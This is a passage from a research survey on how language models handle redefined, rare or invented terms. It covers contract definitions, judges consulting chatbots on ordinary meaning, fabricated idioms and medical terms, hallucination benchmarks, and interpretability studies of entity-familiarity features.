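Giving the model the original definition fixed most errors outside the main contract test. Asking it to explain the term first hardly helped. The table shows how often DeepSeek Flash answered correctly under four conditions.

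| Source of the questions | No definition | Original definition | Definition drafted from the source | Model's own explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Made-up vocabulary | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit glossaries | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 61.6% |
| Exchange documentation | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |

When the model wrote its own explanation, it was given the term's field but not the source. On the made-up vocabulary, adding this explanation corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right answers wrong. Using the original definition instead corrected 209 and made only 6 wrong. A model that lacks the local meaning can only give the usual one or a guess, and its explanation may then make the wrong answer look better supported.

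The original definitions may help partly because they share wording with the correct option. To check this, Wu and Xiao looked at 180 questions about the made-up vocabulary in which shared words did not point to any option. Accuracy still rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the original definition, and fell to 54.4% with the model's own explanation.

The benefit was smaller on real contracts. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the contract's own definition raised its accuracy on 1,500 contract questions from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definition corrected 163 of the model's 320 errors but made 83 right answers wrong. The sample had a higher share of hard questions than the full set. Wu and Xiao estimate that, without definitions, the model's error rate on the full set would be 13.2%.

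A contract definition often depends on other text. "The names in Exhibit A" is of little use without Exhibit A, and in one question that Wu and Xiao reviewed, the necessary exhibit had been blacked out. They had a model label the 157 errors that remained. It attributed 53 to the usual meaning overriding the definition, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links to other information and 15 to inadequate definitions. Nobody has confirmed these labels, so they are only suggestions about where to look.

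On a second set of 671 contract questions, which Wu and Xiao built more closely around the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the definitions in their original wording, but only to 90.3% with a drafted version. People asking a chatbot about a contract are therefore better off pasting in the definition, along with any exhibit it mentions, than summarising it.

Software can do some of this automatically. In a test with 1,200 contract questions, a system that retrieved passages answered 82.1% correctly. Adding the definition of every defined term it detected raised its accuracy to 88.2%.

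### How reliable the answer keys are

A model drafted both the questions and the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may be right. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both supported the key on 18 questions about the made-up vocabulary, but on only 13 about contracts, 5 about the exchange and 3 about Reddit.

The contract figure is a serious limitation. By the Wilson formula, 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 43% to 82%. A key that the two models didn't both support may still be correct, because they saw only excerpts of the longer contracts and may have made mistakes.

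One of the researchers then answered 27 of the 80 questions without seeing the answer keys, and later checked them against the sources. The researcher confirmed 10 keys, judged 14 questions faulty or impossible to answer from the source, and left 3 undecided. One faulty question was worded as if a removal were compulsory when the contract only allowed it, and another listed only the letters A to D as options. The checking models had disagreed on most of the 27, so the share of faulty questions among all 80 is probably lower.

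Removing the 14 faulty questions barely changed how well the small model's risk ratings predicted errors, but this is little evidence about the keys nobody reviewed. The results for the made-up vocabulary are the most reliable, because the researchers chose the meanings themselves and the check supported nearly all the keys. However, the questions about that vocabulary are the least like those a real user would ask.

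The study doesn't show how often missing definitions cause trouble in practice. Adding definitions made little difference on two existing tests based on contracts. Scores changed by at most 0.3 points when models had to find particular clauses, and accuracy rose by 1.1 points when they had to judge whether a contract supported a statement. Many questions about a contract don't depend on exactly what a defined term covers.

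### Judge Newsom asks about "landscaping"

When a contract does not define a disputed word, American courts often ask how ordinary speakers would understand it. A chatbot seems better suited to this question than to interpreting a word the contract redefines, because the answer depends on the word's usual sense.

James Snell, a contractor in Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden cap. After a claim that a child had been injured on the cap, his insurer refused to cover him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), reached the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, in which he described asking chatbots about the word "landscaping".

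Newsom first tried dictionaries, but they didn't settle whether landscaping must involve plants or have an aesthetic purpose. ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. When Newsom asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered that it could be. Google's Bard said it depended on how broadly one defined the word, and that there was no right or wrong answer.

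The court did not have to decide that question, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work did not include building or erecting recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so he lost. As with the distributor's trademarks, the decisive words were in another part of the contract, and a contractor who asked a chatbot only about "landscaping" could have concluded that the policy covered the trampoline.

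### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) considered the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The wording varied, but all the answers involved physical contact or a physical object, such as handcuffs. Newsom took this agreement as a reason to be more confident in the answer.

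The agreement suggests that the answers weren't random. But ten matching answers from one model show only that it tends to give that answer. Wu and Xiao found that when a document had redefined a word, a model's consistency barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among three models is somewhat better evidence, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

The phrase also had a special legal meaning in this court. Two of its earlier decisions had applied it to robbers who used a gun to stop people from leaving, even without touching them. The court followed those decisions and upheld the longer sentence. Newsom thought the decisions were wrong and wanted the full court to overrule them, so he treated the ordinary meaning as the relevant one. A defendant who relied on the chatbots' definition to predict the outcome would have got it wrong.

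### Arguments for consulting a chatbot

Newsom mainly argues that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so reflect how ordinary people use words. Models can also define phrases such as "physically restrained", which dictionaries usually don't list. They cost little or nothing to consult, whereas polling the public about every disputed word would be impractical.

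He also argues that chatbots can make a judge's reasoning more open. Judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, but they can publish the questions they asked a chatbot and every answer it gave. He proposes that judges use chatbots alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools, without letting a chatbot decide a case.

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, recommend looking at many replies instead of a single best one. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether "vehicle" includes objects such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard, running each prompt 100 times. Repeating a prompt can reveal borderline cases that a single answer would hide. If a model said yes 100 times for a bus and 60 times for a skateboard (invented figures), a judge would see that the skateboard was the less certain case for the model. The 60 would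 not mean that 60% of people would call a skateboard a vehicle.

Newsom himself found that ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, though in parts of the United States the word can also mean a knitted cap. He says the person asking should supply more context, which works when the judge already suspects that the word has a regional sense.

### How stable the answers are

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of the practice. It used 138 insurance scenarios that an earlier study had put to more than 1,300 American English speakers. Each scenario gave a policy's wording and described a loss, and the question was whether the policy covered the loss, given how ordinary speakers would understand a particular word. The researchers gave 15 models nine versions of every scenario, reordering the options, adding a negation or asking the model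 to agree or disagree.

Models reached the same conclusion each time in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. With the plainest version of the question, one model denied coverage in all 138 scenarios and two others granted it in all 138, regardless of the details.

GPT-4 was more consistent than this total suggests. It gave the same judgment in all nine versions for only 5 scenarios, but in seven or eight versions for another 120. Some versions were also confusing, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that the person was *not* covered. But even without the four versions that most often produced a different judgment, the models gave the same judgment in all five remaining versions in only 33% of cases.

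The variation matters in court because each side has a reason to look for the wording that gives it the answer it wants. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues got chatbots to support the opposite reading by making small changes to queries like Newsom's. Newsom responds to this concern by arguing that lawyers can also shop around for dictionary definitions, and that publishing the queries would limit the abuse. Publishing them would help only if lawyers included the attempts they discarded.

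### Whether they match what people think

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of the people in the earlier study. At best, GPT-4 matched the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, even after the researchers had used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no. Always answering that the policy covered the loss would have matched the majority in 61%.

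In one scenario, a policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. A sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked and leaked. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed. The prompt included the policy's definition, so a missing passage did not cause this error.

Purushothama and colleagues describe a study of real court cases by another researcher named Martínez, who was not involved in the Spanish vocabulary tests. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople in 78% of the cases, and in 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track public opinion about a word at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge shouldn't rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no dependable sign of when it is wrong.

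Both conclusions can be reasonable because they rest on different comparisons. If judges are no better than a chatbot at predicting how the public understands a word, a chatbot could be a useful second opinion. But appeals courts tend to get the unclear cases, and a second opinion with an error rate near 20% can't do much to settle those.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that asking a chatbot for a word's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. There may not be one for "landscaping", and Bard's reply was arguably more accurate than ChatGPT's because it said so. The same paper reports that Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a chatbot whether being shut in a car for more than an hour when it is 98°F (37°C) outside harms a dog. The answer to that question is easier to check than a definition,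 because evidence about dogs and heat doesn't depend on how people use a word.

Most of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. They report that Petersen and others later tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its judgments changed relatively little with the wording, but they still didn't closely match people's. Greater consistency makes it harder for a lawyer to get a convenient answer by rewording the question, but it also gives a judge who rewords the question as a check fewer signs that the answer might be wrong.

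## Invented sayings and words that do not exist

In April 2025, people found that Google would explain sayings they had just made up. When they searched for an invented sentence followed by the word "meaning", Google often showed an explanation above the results in an AI Overview, a summary written by its Gemini model. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the overview explained this as meaning that you can't fool the same person a second time.

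According to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Greg Jenner posted the badger example on Bluesky and credited the trick to someone on Threads. The programmer Simon Willison thinks a Threads user called writtenbymeaghan was the first to spot it. Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a detailed answer that described the swan as a symbol of something small and harmless. The answer included two links to articles about "black swans", a term for rare and unexpected events. The articles had nothing to do with the saying, but they made the explanation look better supported.

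Google responded that its systems look for the most relevant results even when a search is nonsensical or has a false premise. It called searches with little relevant material on the web "data voids" and said it had made changes to show fewer overviews for them. But a lack of material doesn't fully explain the mistake. When Android Authority tried its own invented phrases, the results page showed an explanation of the saying alongside a notice that nothing matched the exact wording, which was evidence against the saying.

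### A false claim and a reasonable guess

The badger answer quoted in Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* opens with the words "The idiom", which falsely implies that the saying exists. The rest is quite a good interpretation, since to lick someone can mean to defeat them in informal English, and there is a real proverb about being fooled twice. Engadget agreed, calling the explanation a logical attempt and attributing the failure to the assumption that the phrase was an established one.

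A chatbot could offer its guess without falsely claiming that the saying is established, for example "I can't find this saying, but it might mean that nobody falls for the same trick twice". This would help someone who had heard a friend use the saying, and it would stop a learner of English from repeating it as a traditional proverb.

Some of the guesses were also poor. When Engadget's writer searched for "You can't golf without a fish", the overview suggested that the fish was a golf ball, because of its shape. It is fair to call the badger answer a sensible reading of an odd sentence, but not the fish answer.

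### Whether people would guess the same meaning

Researchers can check whether models and people make the same guesses about invented words, even though no dictionary defines them. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Italian speakers on pseudowords, strings of letters that follow a language's spelling patterns but have no established meaning. In one experiment, speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw a pseudoword, such as "troganerio", and chose between two real words, "plotone" (platoon) and "assessore" (councillor). Each experiment had 50 items and 60 speakers.

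The speakers often disagreed. Chen and colleagues measured this with entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone agreed and 1 means an even split. The average was about 0.87, which corresponds to a split of 71% to 29%. Even a model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore have agreed with individual speakers only about 71% of the time.

When both options were pseudowords, the models agreed with individual speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and random choice would give 50%. Of these models, only Minerva, a small one trained mainly on Italian, scored clearly above chance, and only with one of two prompts. FastText, an older program that represents a word by all its overlapping strings of letters, reached 66.3%, but it had an advantage because the original experimenters had used it to choose the items. When the options were real words, the four larger models reached 55.5%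 to 59.7%, about the same as fastText's 58.1%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may be part of the reason. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian diminutive ending, but it splits "silargloipe" into four meaningless pieces. The models may also have been trained on too little Italian. Either way, their responses to a made-up word are poor evidence of how an Italian speaker would respond. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they chose between options rather than writing definitions. An invented saying is easier to interpret because it consists of real words, which may be why the badger answer sounded sensible.

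### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

A model may treat an invented term as real when asked what it means, yet deny that the term exists when asked directly whether it does. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PhantomBench* with 62,411 invented terms and names. They made these by replacing words in real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

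A model judge marked an answer as an error if it presented the term as real without enough warning. Answers that were openly guesses based on the term's parts counted as declining. The table shows the error rates of eight models on a sample of 1,060 terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
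| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Every model made more errors on the second question, which assumes that the term exists, as does adding "meaning" to a Google search. The error rate at least tripled for most models. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse on meanings than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger Llama made almost twice as many errors as the smaller one.

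Some of these errors are milder than others. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a doctor would readily understand it as a skin reaction to the drug. A model that gave this meaning without a warning would be marked wrong, although its only mistake would be presenting the phrase as an established term.

A low error rate can also come from general caution. The models that most often declined to answer about invented terms also tended to decline more often about real ones. Even when a model declines, its reply can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false information about related subjects in 11.

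The wording of a direct question about whether a saying exists also matters. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 200 fabricated Persian sayings. Some were real proverbs with one word changed, such as "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", where the original has the moon. Others reversed a proverb's meaning, imitated the structure of proverbs or invented a reference to Persian culture. The researchers asked whether each saying was real and, separately, whether it was fake.

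| Model | Accepted as real, worse wording | Accepted as real, better wording | Same verdict both times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on more than 60% of the sayings. The main text reports that models did worse when asked "Is it fake?", but the appendix labels the two questions the other way round, so it is unclear whether the models leaned towards "yes" or "no". Every saying was fabricated, so a model that rejected all Persian proverbs would have got a perfect score. A model could do equally well on ChatWords, which lists real words, by accepting every word.

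### Fabricated terms in medical questions

A question about something else can also contain an invented term. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted fabricated details in descriptions of patients. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* reports that they used 300 queries, each with one fabricated detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted an error if a model elaborated on the detail.

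Error rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the six models and the different prompts. Adding a one-line caution to the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Omar and colleagues also found that changing how randomly the models chose words brought no significant improvement. A warning is worth including, but even with one, the best model elaborated on almost a quarter of the fabricated details. A warning might also make a model doubt real but rare terms, which would matter in medicine.

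A wrong answer about a medical term can do more harm than one about a made-up proverb, and the harm varies from case to case. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They object to error rates that give a fabricated citation the same weight as a fabricated treatment protocol, because the two would lead a clinician to do different things. An invented definition of "serum neurostatin" might be harmless in a glossary but dangerous if it persuaded a doctor to rule out a disease.

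### What an existence check can catch

The simplest protection against these inventions is to look up the term. If a good dictionary has no entry for it, the reader has reason to doubt the chatbot's definition. But checking only that a word exists won't catch a wrong definition of a real word. For example, the washbasin definition of "lavacaras" would pass this check because the word is in the dictionary.

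Another task by Hosseini and colleagues shows how much an existence check could miss. They gave the models 200 meanings and asked for a Persian saying that expressed each one. As in the usual definition test, models invented sayings and gave real ones the wrong meaning. For "someone who considers themselves superior to others", a model invented a saying about a mouse in a haystack. For regretting a mistake and resolving not to repeat it, a model offered a real expression, "to break a vow", which implies repeating the mistake. The last column below gives the share of each model's errors that a perfect existence check would have caught.

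| Model | Right | Real saying, wrong meaning | Not a real saying | Errors caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 19.0% | 20.5% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 24.5% | 27.0% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5% | 38.0% | 39.5% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.0% | 23.5% | 69.5% | 75% |

Claude invented the fewest sayings, so checking whether each saying exists would have helped least with its errors. Removing every non-existent saying would have lowered the share of wrong answers from 50% to 41% of those remaining. The check would have been more useful when the models translated English sayings into Persian, where 25% of GPT-4.1's answers weren't real sayings and only 10% were real sayings with the wrong meaning.

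Chatbots can also mistake one word for another. ChatGPT took "seglo", a made-up Spanish word, for "siglo" (century). A user would have to look up "seglo" to find the error, because looking up "siglo" would seem to confirm the answer. If the user had mistyped "siglo", the correction would be welcome, provided the chatbot pointed it out.

Jung and Gonen call this kind of unannounced swap silent substitution, and warn that users are likely to overlook it. In their example, a model asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation" explained the real "death-inducing signaling complex" instead. The same mistake can happen with a real word, as when ChatGPT translated "majaderito", a type of lace, as if it were the word for a fool. Checking that the word exists would not catch this error, because both words are in the dictionary.

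A failed search doesn't prove that a term is invented. When Jung and Gonen gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search, it flagged as real 4.6% of a sample of their supposedly non-existent terms and names. Another check of the original document collection found possible variants of 6.9%, such as the same term with different spacing. Recent slang is an even harder case, as the Korean neologisms in KoAGE showed.

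Leaving the search to a model can introduce new errors. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the models' Persian sayings, using web search to check whether each one existed. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human annotators on only 58% to 76% of answers, depending on the task and the model it was marking, and often classified an invented saying as a real one with the wrong meaning. Gemini agreed with them on 65% to 79%.

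### How newer systems respond

Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often decline to explain invented terms when they search the web first, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect searching to help less with rare terms that do return a few results, and in places such as hospitals, where privacy rules may prevent a search. Their results also suggest that the problem extends to real vocabulary. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of term, how often models declined to explain invented terms correlated strongly with how often they declined to explain rare real ones (0.78), and only weakly with how often they declined to explain common ones (0.31).

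Recent models perform very differently on broader tests of nonsense questions. BullshitBench v2 has 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the questions far more reliably than other companies' models. One of the three judges was a Claude model, which may have helped them slightly. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* page added a chat version of GPT-5.5. It clearly challenged 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The questions contain many kinds of false premise, so these figures aren't rates of wrong definitions.

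Google's AI Overviews now sometimes flag a search as a possible mistake. In October 2026, Schwartz entered a random string and got the reply that it "might have been a typo or random keyboard input" (*Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, 2026). Schwartz believes such replies had already been appearing for a while. They are the right response to gibberish, but an invented saying such as "You can't lick a badger twice" is harder to recognise because it is a grammatical sentence made of ordinary words.

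## What happens inside a model when it recognises a name but lacks the facts

When asked about an unfamiliar term, a chatbot may decline to explain it or confidently explain it wrongly. Tests of its replies can show how often each happens but not why, so researchers have looked at the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer.

For every token, a model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with one kind of input, such as mentions of sport. Researchers can measure how strongly a feature is active, but a feature may accompany an answer without influencing it. They get better evidence of its role by strengthening or weakening it and seeing whether the answer changes.

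### How a familiar name suppresses declining

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know, it apologised and declined to name a sport.

The experiments suggest that the model arrives at these answers as follows:

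1. Any question in a chat activates "can't answer" features, which make a reply that declines more likely.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The question about sport activates features that make the name of some sport more likely.
4. "Michael Jordan" also activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model names a sport.
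5. "Michael Batkin" does not activate the "known entity" features, so the model declines.

This model therefore declines to answer by default. This default probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because outside a chat the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

The researchers then altered the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model state quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. Contrary to this account, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity. The account is probably right but leaves out part of what the model does.

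The same features may explain an error the model made without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known entity" features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by him too.

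The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name well enough to answer instead of declining, but couldn't recall the title of one of his papers. It then gave a likely continuation, the title of a well-known paper from his field. Errors like this tend to sound plausible because the model draws on things that are associated with the name.

### Known and unknown names in open-weight models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features with sparse autoencoders in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state by adding together a few patterns from a very large set. Because it uses only a few at a time, many of the patterns correspond to something a person can name.

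The researchers studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions covered basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between.

For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones. For example, using made-up numbers, a feature active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They chose the features that best separated known from unknown entities across all four entity types. The resulting "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", with an extra "o", and to a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

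To strengthen a feature, the researchers added its pattern to the hidden state:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $d$ is the feature's pattern and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Without any change to its features, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the rate to almost 100% for every type of entity, and could make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered the rate only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

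The added pattern was about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so this result shows that the feature can make the model decline to answer, but not that it normally does. Better evidence comes from altering the model so that it could no longer write the "unknown" pattern into its hidden state. The altered model declined much less often, which suggests that the original relies on the feature.

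The feature also seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts. Some parts of a model collect information about a name and pass it to the point where the answer begins. These parts gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them give less weight to known names too.

When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. A model can lean this way even when it has an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar, which may help explain why yes/no answers were such a poor guide to which Spanish words a model could define.

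### Recognition without reliable facts

A model can learn to recognise a name long before it can answer questions about it reliably. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both abilities in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models. The questions asked who each person was, for 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

A simple classifier that read only the model's internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The invented names were slightly longer on average, but length alone reached no more than 0.68. The models' answers about the famous athletes were far less reliable:

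| Model size | Athletes with all answers right, strict marking | Athletes passed, lenient marking |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict column is a little harsh, because a model had to be right all five times and the judge made no allowance for answers cut off by a length limit. In many of the real errors, the model identified the subject correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

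The sign of unfamiliarity also hardly ever led the Bielik models to decline. In 2,520 answers, a third of them about invented athletes, they declined only twice and hedged once. Recognition may control declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but models don't automatically have that link.

Even a model that declines may do so for a different reason. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B, some about events before the model's training cutoff and others about later events. The last column shows the guess rate, which excludes correct answers.

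| Questions about | Right | Declined | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Events before the cutoff (296) | 140 | 0 | 156 | 100% |
| Events after the cutoff (488) | 95 | 147 | 246 | 63% |

The model never declined a question about earlier events, although many of these were obscure. For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, it confidently gave the wrong name (the winner was Rod Steiger). Almost every question about later events mentioned a year, and Kazei concludes that this model declines in response to the cutoff cue rather than a lack of knowledge. A question about a rare word usually contains no such cue.

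### From names to dictionary words

All of these experiments used the names of people, works and places, or questions about events. None tested whether familiarity features lead a model to give a wrong definition of a dictionary word.

The closest test on ordinary vocabulary is *From Tokens to Words* (2024). It compared hidden states in Llama 2 7B for real English words and for meaningless strings made from the same kinds of tokens. For each string, a program found the four labelled examples with the most similar hidden states and used their labels to guess whether the string was a word. The study concludes that models represent words and nonwords differently, so a model has some internal information about whether a string is a word. The experiment did not test whether a model would define a string or decline to define it.

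It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that a similar mechanism works for words. If it does, a word that a model has seen a few times could seem familiar enough to keep the model from declining to define it, even though the model never learned its meaning. This might be why ChatGPT defined "lavacaras" as a washbasin but said it did not know "destripaterrones". Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company hasn't released the models' parameters.

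The mechanism would also fit the repeated wrong answers on words that a contract redefines. A word such as "trademarks" is familiar, so a signal that tracks familiarity would not show that the contract uses it differently.

Unlike the name "Michael Batkin", which gives no clue to the sport he plays, the word "lavacaras" has parts that suggest a meaning. A model could therefore build a wrong definition from the parts without recognising the whole word. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could find familiarity features for words in an open-weight model, then weaken them for words that the model defines wrongly. If the model then declined to define those words while still defining others correctly, the account based on names would probably apply to vocabulary too.

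### Declining when a word is unfamiliar

A developer could try to reduce wrong answers by making a model decline to answer whenever its internal activity suggests that a name or word is unfamiliar. Steering experiments, which change a feature to alter a model's behaviour, show some of the difficulties.

Kazei found a pattern in the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B that distinguished questions the model was about to decline from those it was about to answer wrongly. Strengthening this pattern made most wrong answers open as if the model were declining, typically with a phrase starting with "As". Only about a third of these replies went on to decline, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without changing its hidden state, worked equally well.

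The steering seems to have changed how the reply began, not what the model knew. Steering in the opposite direction turned most of the declined answers into wrong ones but left the correct answers intact. In Gemma 2 2B, very strong steering made the model decline in 87% of replies, but gentler steering did so in only 30% to 40%.

Another difficulty is that the model could have answered questions about some unfamiliar names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a rule based on familiarity makes a model decline to answer more often when asked about little-known entities. It also reports that steering can stop a model from declining as easily as it can make it decline.

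For words, how much this drawback matters depends on the vocabulary. If Llama 3.3 70B had declined to define any Mainz dialect words, it would have lost 116 correct definitions and avoided 1,735 wrong ones. GPT-4 defined rare English words about as well as common ones, so declining to define the rare ones could remove many correct definitions to prevent a few wrong ones.

Familiarity also doesn't reliably predict errors about things the model recognises. Brzezinka found that separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder than separating famous names from invented ones. Ferrando and colleagues searched for a feature that directly predicts wrong answers and found one in the chat version of an older Gemma model. It is active on text about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC of 0.73 is better than chance,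 but a chatbot that relied on it would still miss many errors and decline some questions it could answer correctly.

### Errors on facts that the model knew

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, two students were taking a difficult test, and the text contained a few spelling mistakes and said that guessing was better than leaving a blank.

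Some of the answers became wrong. The researchers used three measures of how certain the model seemed, including the probability it gave to the first token of its answer. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. In models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold.

Chat training made this problem worse. After the child's introduction, the basic Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its errors, while the chat version assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its errors. Gemma 2 27B seemed as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

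Random variation does not explain these errors. For the chat version of Mistral, 36% of the high-certainty errors that occurred after at least one of the two introductions occurred after both, compared with 8% when the researchers drew errors at random. The rates don't show how common the problem is in everyday use, because the researchers chose introductions they knew would cause errors.

Making the model decline when its certainty is low would not prevent these errors, but a simpler prompt might, since the models had answered the plain questions correctly. Someone asking about a word may get a better answer by leaving out irrelevant background, though the sentence where the word appeared is still worth including.

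### Errors that rewording corrects

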